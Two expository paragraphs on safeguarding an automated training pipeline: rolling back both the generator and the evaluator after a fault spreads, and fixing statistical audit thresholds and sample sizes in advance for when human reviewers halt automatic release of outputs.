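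After harmful training, the designer should restore both the generator and the evaluator to versions from before the fault began to spread. Restoring only the generator would leave an evaluator that still accepts outputs with the fault. The designer should also remove the outputs accepted since then from the training data, or have people check them, because the next training round could otherwise reintroduce the fault. These steps are possible only if the pipeline keeps its old models and records which versions produced and accepted each output.

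The designer should set the rule for stopping automatic release before the audit begins. Suppose at most 5 per cent of released outputs may be bad, and people check 300 of them. If they find 8 or fewer bad outputs, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below the limit, and automatic release can continue. If they find 22 or more, the designer can be equally confident that the share is above the limit, and automatic release should stop. If they find between 9 and 21, the sample is too small to decide, and people can review outputs before release while they label a second sample. The designer should also fix the size of that sample in advance, because adding labels until the result looks good would make the error rate seem lower than it is.
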